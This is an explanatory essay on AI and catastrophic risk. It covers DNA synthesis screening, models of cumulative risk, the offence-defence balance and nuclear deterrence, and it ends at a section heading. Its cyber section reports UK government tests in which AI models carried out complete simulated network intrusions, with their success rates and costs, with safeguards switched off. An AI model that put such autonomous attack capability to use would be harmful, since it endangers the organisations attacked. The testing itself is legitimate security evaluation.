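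A biologist can send a genetic sequence to a company as text and receive the DNA by post. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls suppliers one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge of biology and the ability to use it. How long governments took to require screening is a separate question from what screening can detect.

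| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Scientists in New York State report that they have made infectious poliovirus from DNA they ordered by mail |
| October 2010 | The US health department issues its first screening guidance, which is voluntary |
| April 2024 | The White House issues a framework for federally funded buyers |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days |
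| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement, NSTM-6 |
| October 2027 | The new policy takes full effect |

That is 17 years from the first guidance to enforceable rules, and 25 years from the poliovirus experiment. In the last stage, the White House missed its own deadline by 15 months, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Meanwhile, suppliers had to work out which standard applied. ChinaTalk describes the administration as having dropped the 2024 framework in 2025, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote in October 2026 that the framework's standard would change on the 13th. It would go from catching sequences that resemble known threats to catching sequences that are dangerous because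 of what they do. Officials had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

The new policy is much stronger than voluntary guidance. Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

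The requirement still doesn't close the lag. It applies only to people who receive federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that it covers only new synthesis machines, although laboratories already have many older ones, according to an account in *Science* relayed in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Manufacturers may offer to buy back the older machines but don't have to. Collingridge's dilemma predicts this kind of difficulty, because the safeguards would have been easier to build in before laboratories bought the machines.

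NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier. Two bills are pending, and NTI proposes giving the Commerce Department a year after enactment to write the rules. Even if Congress passed a law early in 2027, the rules might not appear until 2028. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

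Other countries have not solved the problem either. Britain published guidance in 2024, and *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Straits Times, August 2026) reported that ministers were considering a law. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market.

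Mandatory screening should have been easy to adopt. Hopkins notes that both American parties and the industry support it, and the heads of several leading AI companies called for it in an open letter in June 2026. The delay may reflect governments' priorities more than how fast they can act, because no attack with synthetic DNA had forced them to respond. They moved faster during Covid, when people were dying. But waiting for a disaster before acting is a poor way to guard against a catastrophe that might leave nobody able to respond.

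### Fifty years without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, came into force in 1975 and still has no system for checking that members comply. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme while it was a member. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 member states set up a working group to consider verification again.

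The obstacles to verifying a ban on biological weapons differ from those in DNA screening. Laboratories that make vaccines and laboratories that make weapons use much of the same equipment, and governments and companies don't want foreign inspectors to see their secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons but can't easily verify or enforce an agreement. Faster paperwork would not have produced a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. AI might help if it made inspections possible without exposing secrets, though states would still have to accept the inspections.

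### Could AI speed up governance too?

The main reply is that the systems that speed up research could also speed up government. AI could draft rules, sort thousands of public comments, test screening software and monitor compliance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could warn politicians of a policy's consequences, and AI negotiators could compare two governments' secrets, work out a deal and then delete the secrets. They also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for a couple of months. If AI can correct mistaken beliefs that quickly, it might make public debate faster and better informed.

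These are real possibilities, but drafting took up less than half of the time that went into the DNA rules. AI could help NIST write standards and test software, which may matter, since Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do quickly and that its funding is uncertain. But AI could not make a president treat the subject as urgent, find votes in Congress or appropriate the money. The policy also allows 340 days for a phased introduction, because suppliers and laboratories have to change how they work.

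Some of these delays come from rules that governments can change. A legislature can shorten a 15-day notice period or give an agency emergency powers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants who handle sensitive work in the US and Britain could not easily use the best AI models in 2025. Governments could make access easier by revising their procurement and security rules.

Other steps take people's time whatever tools they have. Officials have to understand a problem well enough to be responsible for the decision, treaty partners have to build trust in an arrangement, and voters need a chance to object. Studying a technology's effects on people over five years still takes five years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. A government that skipped consultation to keep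 pace would make that easier.

AI may help people make a dangerous technology before it can help govern that technology, or before officials trust its advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend doing the slow parts of governance early. Governments could agree in advance on a trigger for emergency measures, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. They could also slow the fastest period down, for example by requiring safety tests before release. More surprisingly, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest speeding up AI software now, to leave less room for sudden improvement later and spread the change over a longer time.

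Early preparation can remove the delay of negotiating and drafting rules, but it helps less with the problem Collingridge described, which is that a new technology's effects are hard to foresee. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that nobody in 1925 could have predicted exactly what challenges the next hundred years of technology would bring. Because governments can write rules in advance only for dangers that somebody has already imagined, MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend general improvements in how leaders get advice and make decisions.

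## Does faster progress raise or lower cumulative risk?

Slower technological progress would give institutions more time to govern each invention, but it would also leave people exposed for longer to existing dangers such as nuclear arsenals. Whether AI-driven acceleration raises or lowers total risk depends on which effect is larger.

### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk, which he calls step risk. State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Each year that countries keep nuclear weapons carries some chance of nuclear war, and each year that humanity lives on only one planet carries some chance of a large asteroid or comet impact. Transition risk arises once, during a change such as the arrival of a new technology.

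If state risk is r per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T

because civilisation has to survive every one of those years. If progress brings k new technologies, and each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Faster progress shortens the time spent exposed to a danger (T) but doesn't change the number of risky inventions (k), since the same inventions still arrive. It therefore reduces state risk and has no effect on transition risk unless haste changes the chance of catastrophe from each invention (p). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same accounting to AI development, where the catastrophe is humans losing control of AI. During a pause, there is no danger from moving to a stronger model, but the danger from models already in use continues.

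### A worked example

Suppose that state risk is 0.1 per cent a year and that a century of progress brings ten dangerous technologies. The table compares a century of progress at normal speed with the same progress made in ten years. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Path | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years, p = 1% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 10 years, p = 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
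| 10 years, p = 1.89% | 1.0% | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| 10 years, p = 3% | 1.0% | 26.3% | 27.0% |

The fast path is much safer if haste doesn't affect p, but much more dangerous if haste triples p, perhaps because regulators have less time to learn about each technology. The two paths carry equal risk when p is about 1.9 per cent.

A rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. Haste can add about r × (years saved) ÷ k to the risk of each technology before it cancels the benefit. Here that is 0.1 per cent × 90 ÷ 10, or 0.9 percentage points. This margin is proportional to r. If state risk were 0.003 per cent a year, roughly what Ord's estimates imply, haste could raise p only from 1 per cent to about 1.03 per cent before the benefit was gone.

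The example also leaves out any risk after the ten technologies have arrived, which happens on the fast path with 90 years of the century left. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.1 per cent for those 90 years, both paths would have a cumulative risk of 18.2 per cent by the end of the century. Acceleration therefore reduces state risk only if it leads to a safer condition.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

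In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) try to explain why a richer and more advanced world might be safer. Aschenbrenner's 2019 first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, suggested that humanity might be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for safety.

The model initially has no safety policy. The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, and it depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), so a cumulative risk of 0.43 gives a 65 per cent chance of survival.

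Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at every level and so halves X. In this version of the model, that holds however dangerous the worst period is, contrary to what a commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected, because speed shortens that period by the same proportion as the rest. But the hazard may still rise at first, so people who look only a decade or two ahead could be right that acceleration makes their own lives more dangerous.

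If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any constant rate of progress. So the result depends on the hazard falling, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner add safety spending to explain why it might. Their hazard function becomes

δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest, 1 − x, for safety, by banning risky production methods or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to x. A planner chooses x to make the most of people's welfare, discounting the future.

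As technology advances, people have more to lose if civilisation ends, and giving up a little consumption matters less to them. In the model, the planner spends nothing on safety at first, and the hazard grows α times as fast as technology. At some point safety becomes worth buying, and eventually the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea in economics that pollution first grows with wealth and then declines as people pay to clean it up.

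Acceleration then lowers risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous level and because the prospect of a richer future makes the planner more careful now.

One simulation starts with a 0.1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe and lets technology grow at 2 per cent a year. The annual risk peaks at nearly 0.2 per cent about 25 years from now, and in the long run falls by about 0.4 per cent of its value each year. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off catastrophe risk of just over 1 per cent from the leap itself would cancel the gain.

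### What the result needs

The model requires β to be greater than α, which means the hazard would fall if people kept their consumption constant and spent all the gains from new technology on safety. If β is not greater than α, no level of safety spending short of giving up consumption altogether would be enough.

It also requires γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, to be greater than 1. At γ = 1.5, the value used in the simulation, doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of an extra pound to them by about 65 per cent. If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption remains so valuable that the planner never spends enough on safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, but those estimates come from everyday choices about saving and spending, which are very different from choices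 about human extinction.

In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where every new technology carries a fixed risk, a planner with γ above 1 eventually stops developing technology because the extra consumption isn't worth the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar result for a world in which extinction risk rises with consumption and nobody reduces it. In that world, a planner with the equivalent parameter above 1 would almost never choose to have transformative AI. So the preferences that lead rich societies to buy safety also lead them to refuse risks that money can't reduce.

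Finally, everything that affects the hazard has to speed up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample where it doesn't. Suppose that safety institutions improve on their own timetable, dividing the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years, while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. With k = 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. If AI speeds up laboratories but not legislatures, the world may be closer to this counterexample than to the main model.

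The assumption also leaves out choices about which technologies to speed up or discourage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research.

### When haste makes each technology riskier

In a second version of the model, the hazard also depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). At ζ = 1, each technology carries the same risk however quickly it arrives, as in the first two rows of the table above. If ζ is greater than 1, faster progress makes each technology more dangerous. Progress ten times as fast multiplies each technology's risk by 10^(ζ−1), so the worked example breaks even at a ζ of about 1.28.

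Without safety policy, acceleration raises transition risk if ζ is above 1. With ideal policy, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration after safety spending has begun lowers risk unless ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the β and γ in their simulation.

That threshold is very lenient, and they warn that it depends heavily on a convenient assumption about safety spending. In the model, one safety measure protects against every experiment running at the time, so safety costs less when risky experiments run all at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases fits this assumption because it covers ten laboratories as well as one, but protective equipment doesn't because every laboratory needs its own. They say the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

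According to the abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive" and may easily be high. The safest rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

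Even if the safest speed is above zero, it could be much slower than today's. In the worked example, if the risk of each technology rises in proportion to speed (ζ = 2), the safest speed is almost exactly the normal one when state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, but about a sixth of normal when state risk is 0.003 per cent a year. The newsletter's author, Web Smith, concludes from the paper that slowing progress usually raises the chance that civilisation fails, which goes further than the passage he quotes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth reduces risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

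### What would a year's delay of superintelligence do?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates how a specific delay in the arrival of superintelligence, defined as an AI much better than the best humans in practically every field, would affect existential risk. It treats that arrival as a transition risk and assumes that a superintelligence that shares human values would then protect humanity from every other danger. A delay would give researchers more time to make superintelligence safe but prolong exposure to those other dangers.

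He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research would bring this down to near zero in a straight line over about 50 years. Each year of delay then removes about 1 percentage point of risk. For the other side of the comparison he uses Ord's estimates:

| Effect of one year's delay | Change in existential risk |
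|---|---|
| Research on making AI safe | −1 percentage point |
| Natural hazards | +0.0001 points |
| All state risks, including nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics | +0.003 points |

On these figures, delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, so McAleese concludes that it would be wise if state risks were the only other danger. That conclusion would hold even if his guesses were far off. If a year of research removed only a tenth of a percentage point of risk, delay would still remove much more risk than it added.

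The comparison is much closer once McAleese adds other dangerous technologies. He combines Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other and unforeseen man-made risks to get about 8 per cent for the century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. He suggests that acceleration might reduce total risk if these other risks are higher than AI's or increasing. Whether acceleration reduces total risk depends on how much risk a year's delay adds and removes, not on the century totals. Spread evenly over a century, 8 per cent is about 0.08 points a year, or roughly a twelfth of what he expects a year of research to remove. If most of it fell within one decade, the yearly figure in that decade would be about 0.8 points and the two effects would nearly cancel.

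His categories also overlap here. He counts engineered pandemics as a transition risk, but the ability to make a pathogen persists after its first dangerous year and becomes a state risk that grows as more people acquire the ability.

The estimate of 1 point a year is weaker still. McAleese offers no data for it and notes that safety research probably becomes more useful as researchers learn which kind of AI they will have to make safe. A year gained early might therefore be worth much less than a year gained late. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a unit of safety research provides.

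McAleese also says that state risk is so low that humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much of it. By his own figures, a delay that long would add about 3 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics this century. In his estimates, research also brings no further benefit after 50 years, because the risk it reduces has reached zero by then.

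### Would governments buy enough safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who buys safety whenever the benefit justifies the cost. They acknowledge that if policy is far from ideal, acceleration could help less or even do harm, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional cost-benefit standards. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's first draft objected that fear of rivals can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a country becomes. In that case, greater wealth may just let both sides buy more weapons.

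*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this kind of rivalry between companies racing to build human-level AI. Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it makes the technology more dangerous depends on which side of a threshold the companies are. Mergers, regulation and binding commitments change how companies trade speed against safety. The hazard in the model is AI itself, but the lesson that wealth alone can't be relied on to produce caution applies to any technology that several rivals are racing to build.

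According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad made a different objection to the earlier version of the model. He argued that it treats consumption as the driver of existential risk, although technology probably drives the worst risks, so spending less on consumption might not help. The 2024 version ties the hazard directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers him. It does answer his point about what causes the risk, but the model still assumes that money can reduce that risk, through the condition that β is greater than α.

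### Are the risks independent?

The formulas for state and transition risk multiply chances of survival, which is correct only if the events are independent. Otherwise, the formulas can overstate or understate the risk. If the ten technologies in the worked example shared one hidden flaw, so that either all of them caused a catastrophe or none did, their combined risk would be 1 per cent instead of 9.6 per cent.

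McAleese also expects war or severe climate change to damage cooperation and encourage countries to develop risky technologies recklessly. His figure of 0.003 points counts only the direct risk from each, so it understates the risk added by delay. Ord's guess that great-power war contributes 1.7 points of existential risk in a century comes to about 0.017 points a year, more than five times McAleese's figure. That is still small beside the 1 point a year by which McAleese assumes safety research reduces risk, but it would matter if the research achieved much less.

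### Stagnation and pauses

Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise that stagnation is not safe either. If progress stopped for good while some yearly risk remained, catastrophe would eventually be certain. They imagine returning the world to 1924 technology. The yearly risk might be lower, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the last century, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

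However, "eventually" can mean a very long time. At 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe within 500 years is 63 per cent. At 0.003 per cent a year, it is about 1.5 per cent, and the average wait is more than 30,000 years. Stopping for good would also leave people without the technology to deflect an asteroid or survive a large eruption, but those risks are lower still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the chance of natural hazards causing extinction is less than 1 in 870,000 a year.

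Most proposals to slow AI are for a pause of months or a few years, so the case against permanent stagnation has little bearing on them. A ten-year pause would add about 1 percentage point of state risk if that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and 0.03 points if it is 0.003 per cent a year.

The timing of a pause may matter more than its length. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause early in a rapid AI take-off, spent on safety research, adds less than 2 per cent to the risk while it lasts and cuts the total risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan fitted the model to those two totals, which are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't evidence that a pause would work. But the scenario shows how state risk can make a late pause a bad idea. By the end of the take-off, just running the most capable models is so dangerous that a one-month pause with them still in use would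 carry a risk of more than 40 per cent.

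## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

The risk a new technology adds depends partly on whether it helps people who want to cause harm more than those trying to prevent it. Researchers call this the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe it informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. One common measure is the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an army must spend $3 million to defeat an opponent that spent $1 million on defence, the ratio is 3 to 1 and the defender has the advantage.

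The balance between attack and defense depends on who is fighting, over what and with which weapons, so AI could help defenders in one field, attackers in another, and both sides in a third. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tools that find flaws in software may help malicious people identify and exploit them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes how the legal scholar Swire contrasts software with land mines. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and outside programmers help to fix them. An army that published a map of its land mines would help attackers and learn almost nothing in return.

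*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence either way. That is reasonable policy advice, but anyone estimating how AI changes the risk of a catastrophe still needs to know which way the balance is moving.

### How the balance changes with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe mainly argue that the balance can shift when both sides do more of the same thing. A wall along half a border is little use because an invader can go around it. If both sides double their spending, the defender can finish the wall. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany took advantage of the gap.

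They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a system contains N undiscovered flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker makes effort A and the defender makes effort D. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. The expected number of usable flaws is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender missed. The table applies the formula to a system with ten flaws.

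| Attacker's effort | Defender makes equal effort | Defender makes half the effort | Defender does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When attackers and defenders put equal but small efforts into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort by both sides mostly helps the attacker, but once the defender can find nearly all the flaws, it helps the defender. If AI makes flaws easier for everyone to find, it has the same effect as extra effort by both sides, so it could make systems less secure at first and more secure later.

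The other two columns show what happens if defenders don't keep up. If they put in half as much effort as attackers, the worst point comes later and is twice as bad. If they do nothing, they never reach the safer stage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this objection to the scaling argument, which assumes that companies will invest in defence.

The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which could happen if they use similar AI tools. New flaws help attackers, and AI will probably lead to more of them by helping programmers produce more code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive long-run advantage if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

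Defenders can't always cover every line of attack. Suppose an attacker fires missiles at a warship, each missile faces one interceptor that works 80 per cent of the time, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce two hits on average, and a hundred produce twenty. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a solid barrier.

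### What sets the balance

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends partly on who has access to it. Leading AI developers may always have better models than the people misusing older ones, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that this lead doesn't guarantee they can defend against the misuse. Even a very capable system for predicting protein structures might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one. The lead may also shrink if performance in a field approaches a limit.

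Having many targets tends to favour attackers, who may need only one success. If 500 water companies each have a 99 per cent chance of repelling an attack, the chance that all of them repel it is less than 1 per cent. Software defenders can partly offset this because a supplier can write one fix and send it to every customer.

The more harm a single failure can do, the more reliable a defence has to be. Banks can tolerate some card fraud, but a single escape of a contagious pathogen could start a pandemic. Attacks on power, water or communications fall in between. People may cope with a blackout in an ordinary week, but one during a pandemic or after a nuclear strike could shut down hospitals and stop food deliveries when people most needed them.

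A defence works only once people have installed it. An attacker can use a new tool immediately, while a hospital has to buy it, train staff and check that a repair won't break other equipment. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also names the breadth and adaptability of an AI system's abilities as factors, and calls for researchers to develop measurable indicators for them. Without measurements, researchers can use these factors to suggest which way the balance between attack and defence might move, but not how far.

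### The British tests

Cyber security has the best measurements so far. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

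Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted. The test could no longer measure them well, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI also builds simulated company networks and asks models to carry out a whole attack without human help. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The table gives results from the May post and from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

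| Simulated network | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two networks had no active defences, and the models started with access to them. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. They spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, an attacker could try 500 targets for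 $84,000, although real networks would vary in difficulty.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Peter Haigh of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

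The tests are strong evidence that AI models have become much better at attacking networks, but weak evidence about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because nobody was using AI to defend those networks. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests, which should make them more informative.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Evidence about defenders is thinner. AISI reports that cyber defenders have made significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, but its post gives no figures for these advances or for how quickly the flaws are repaired. Repair could easily become the bottleneck. A company that discovers ten flaws a week and takes four weeks to fix each one has about 40 unrepaired at any time. If AI multiplies its discoveries by ten, the backlog grows to 400, and keeping it at 40 would require fixing each flaw in under three days. Haigh urged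 organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days".

When attackers and defenders use similar tools to find the same flaws, defenders benefit only if they fix those flaws before attackers can use them.

The danger extends beyond simulations to real attacks on governments. AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some online services for days at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits. These reports don't show how much AI contributed, and the attackers might have succeeded without it.

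### Differential technology development

Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. It can work even if people will eventually invent both the weapon and the defence, and it doesn't require slowing technology as a whole.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He favours faster progress in technologies that make people safer without giving a government or company more control over them, such as protection against airborne disease and more secure software. That condition rules out some defences that differential development alone might allow, such as the close surveillance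 Bostrom discusses.

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply the idea to AI applications. They doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build whatever is profitable soon after it becomes possible. Extra effort might speed up the most commercially attractive tools by only weeks or months, but it might speed up tools that few customers would pay for by many months or even years.

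One argument is that developing defences even slightly sooner could matter a lot when AI is improving quickly. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model released six months later can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in month 12 and the matching defence in month 15. Speeding up the defence by four months would reverse the order and leave a month to deploy it. Speeding it up by one month would still cut the dangerous period from three months to two.

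Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose several ways to do this:

- People can collect specialised training data and build tests that measure performance on a protective task, since developers tend to improve what they can measure.
- Engineers can build software around an existing model to make it better at a particular job, even if the next model will make that work obsolete.
- Companies and governments can reserve computing power for protective research, which will matter more as AI does more of the research.
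- Organisations can remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as poor interfaces, privacy concerns and a lack of trust.

These measures are attractive partly because a single organisation can usually start on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous application may require many developers to agree. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on protective applications now, and that the share could reasonably pass half later. These figures are their judgement about priorities, not results from projects that have already changed the order in which applications arrive.

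They also concede that some of these tools could do harm, especially those that help groups coordinate. A clique could use them to gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them well.

### Can anyone steer the order if both sides use the same models?

The argument for speeding up protective tools works best when attack and defence are separate products, which they often aren't in cyber security. The skills that GPT-6.2 Astra used to break into Zero Energy would also help a company find weaknesses in its own network, so no developer could have released the defensive skills a year before the offensive ones.

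AI developers can still influence who gets the capability first. They can give software suppliers and infrastructure operators early access, and put safeguards on the public version so that it refuses to help with attacks. Defenders also know their own systems and can search new software for flaws before releasing it, which no outside attacker can do.

The head start that early access gives defenders could end when a rival developer releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, or when someone gets round the existing safeguards. AISI expects that access to capabilities now under control may spread over time. If defenders have a six-month head start, an organisation that finds and fixes its flaws in two months is ready four months before attackers gain access, but one that takes nine months is exposed for three months. Early access therefore helps well-run organisations most, and may do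 little for a small water company with old equipment and no security staff.

Some defences don't depend on the newest AI models, so people can build them now. Haigh's advice includes disconnecting old systems that nobody can repair, keeping tested backups and practising recovery from an attack. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, which suggests that many organisations have yet to follow it.

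## Does AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

AI could make nuclear war more likely by misleading leaders, rushing their decisions or threatening the weapons they rely on for deterrence. It could also make nuclear war less likely, mainly by giving leaders better warning of an attack. There is no agreed estimate of the net effect, so any answer depends on how plausible each mechanism is.

### Deterrence and second-strike forces

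A state deters a nuclear attack by convincing its rivals that it would retaliate with devastating force. This requires a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack, along with the leaders and communications needed to use them. Countries therefore hide missiles in submarines, move them on trucks or bury them in hardened silos. When two rivals both have secure second-strike forces, neither gains by striking first, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. A state that thinks its forces are vulnerable has a reason to use them early in a crisis, before it loses them.

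In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) consider nuclear weapons a much more likely route from military AI to global catastrophe than swarms of autonomous weapons, which they doubt could kill a million people in the near future. The American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Ord thought that nuclear risk had risen by 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI, and Maas and colleagues add another, the development of faster missiles. Any estimate of AI's effect on nuclear risk therefore has to start from a baseline that was already rising.

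### Six routes to escalation

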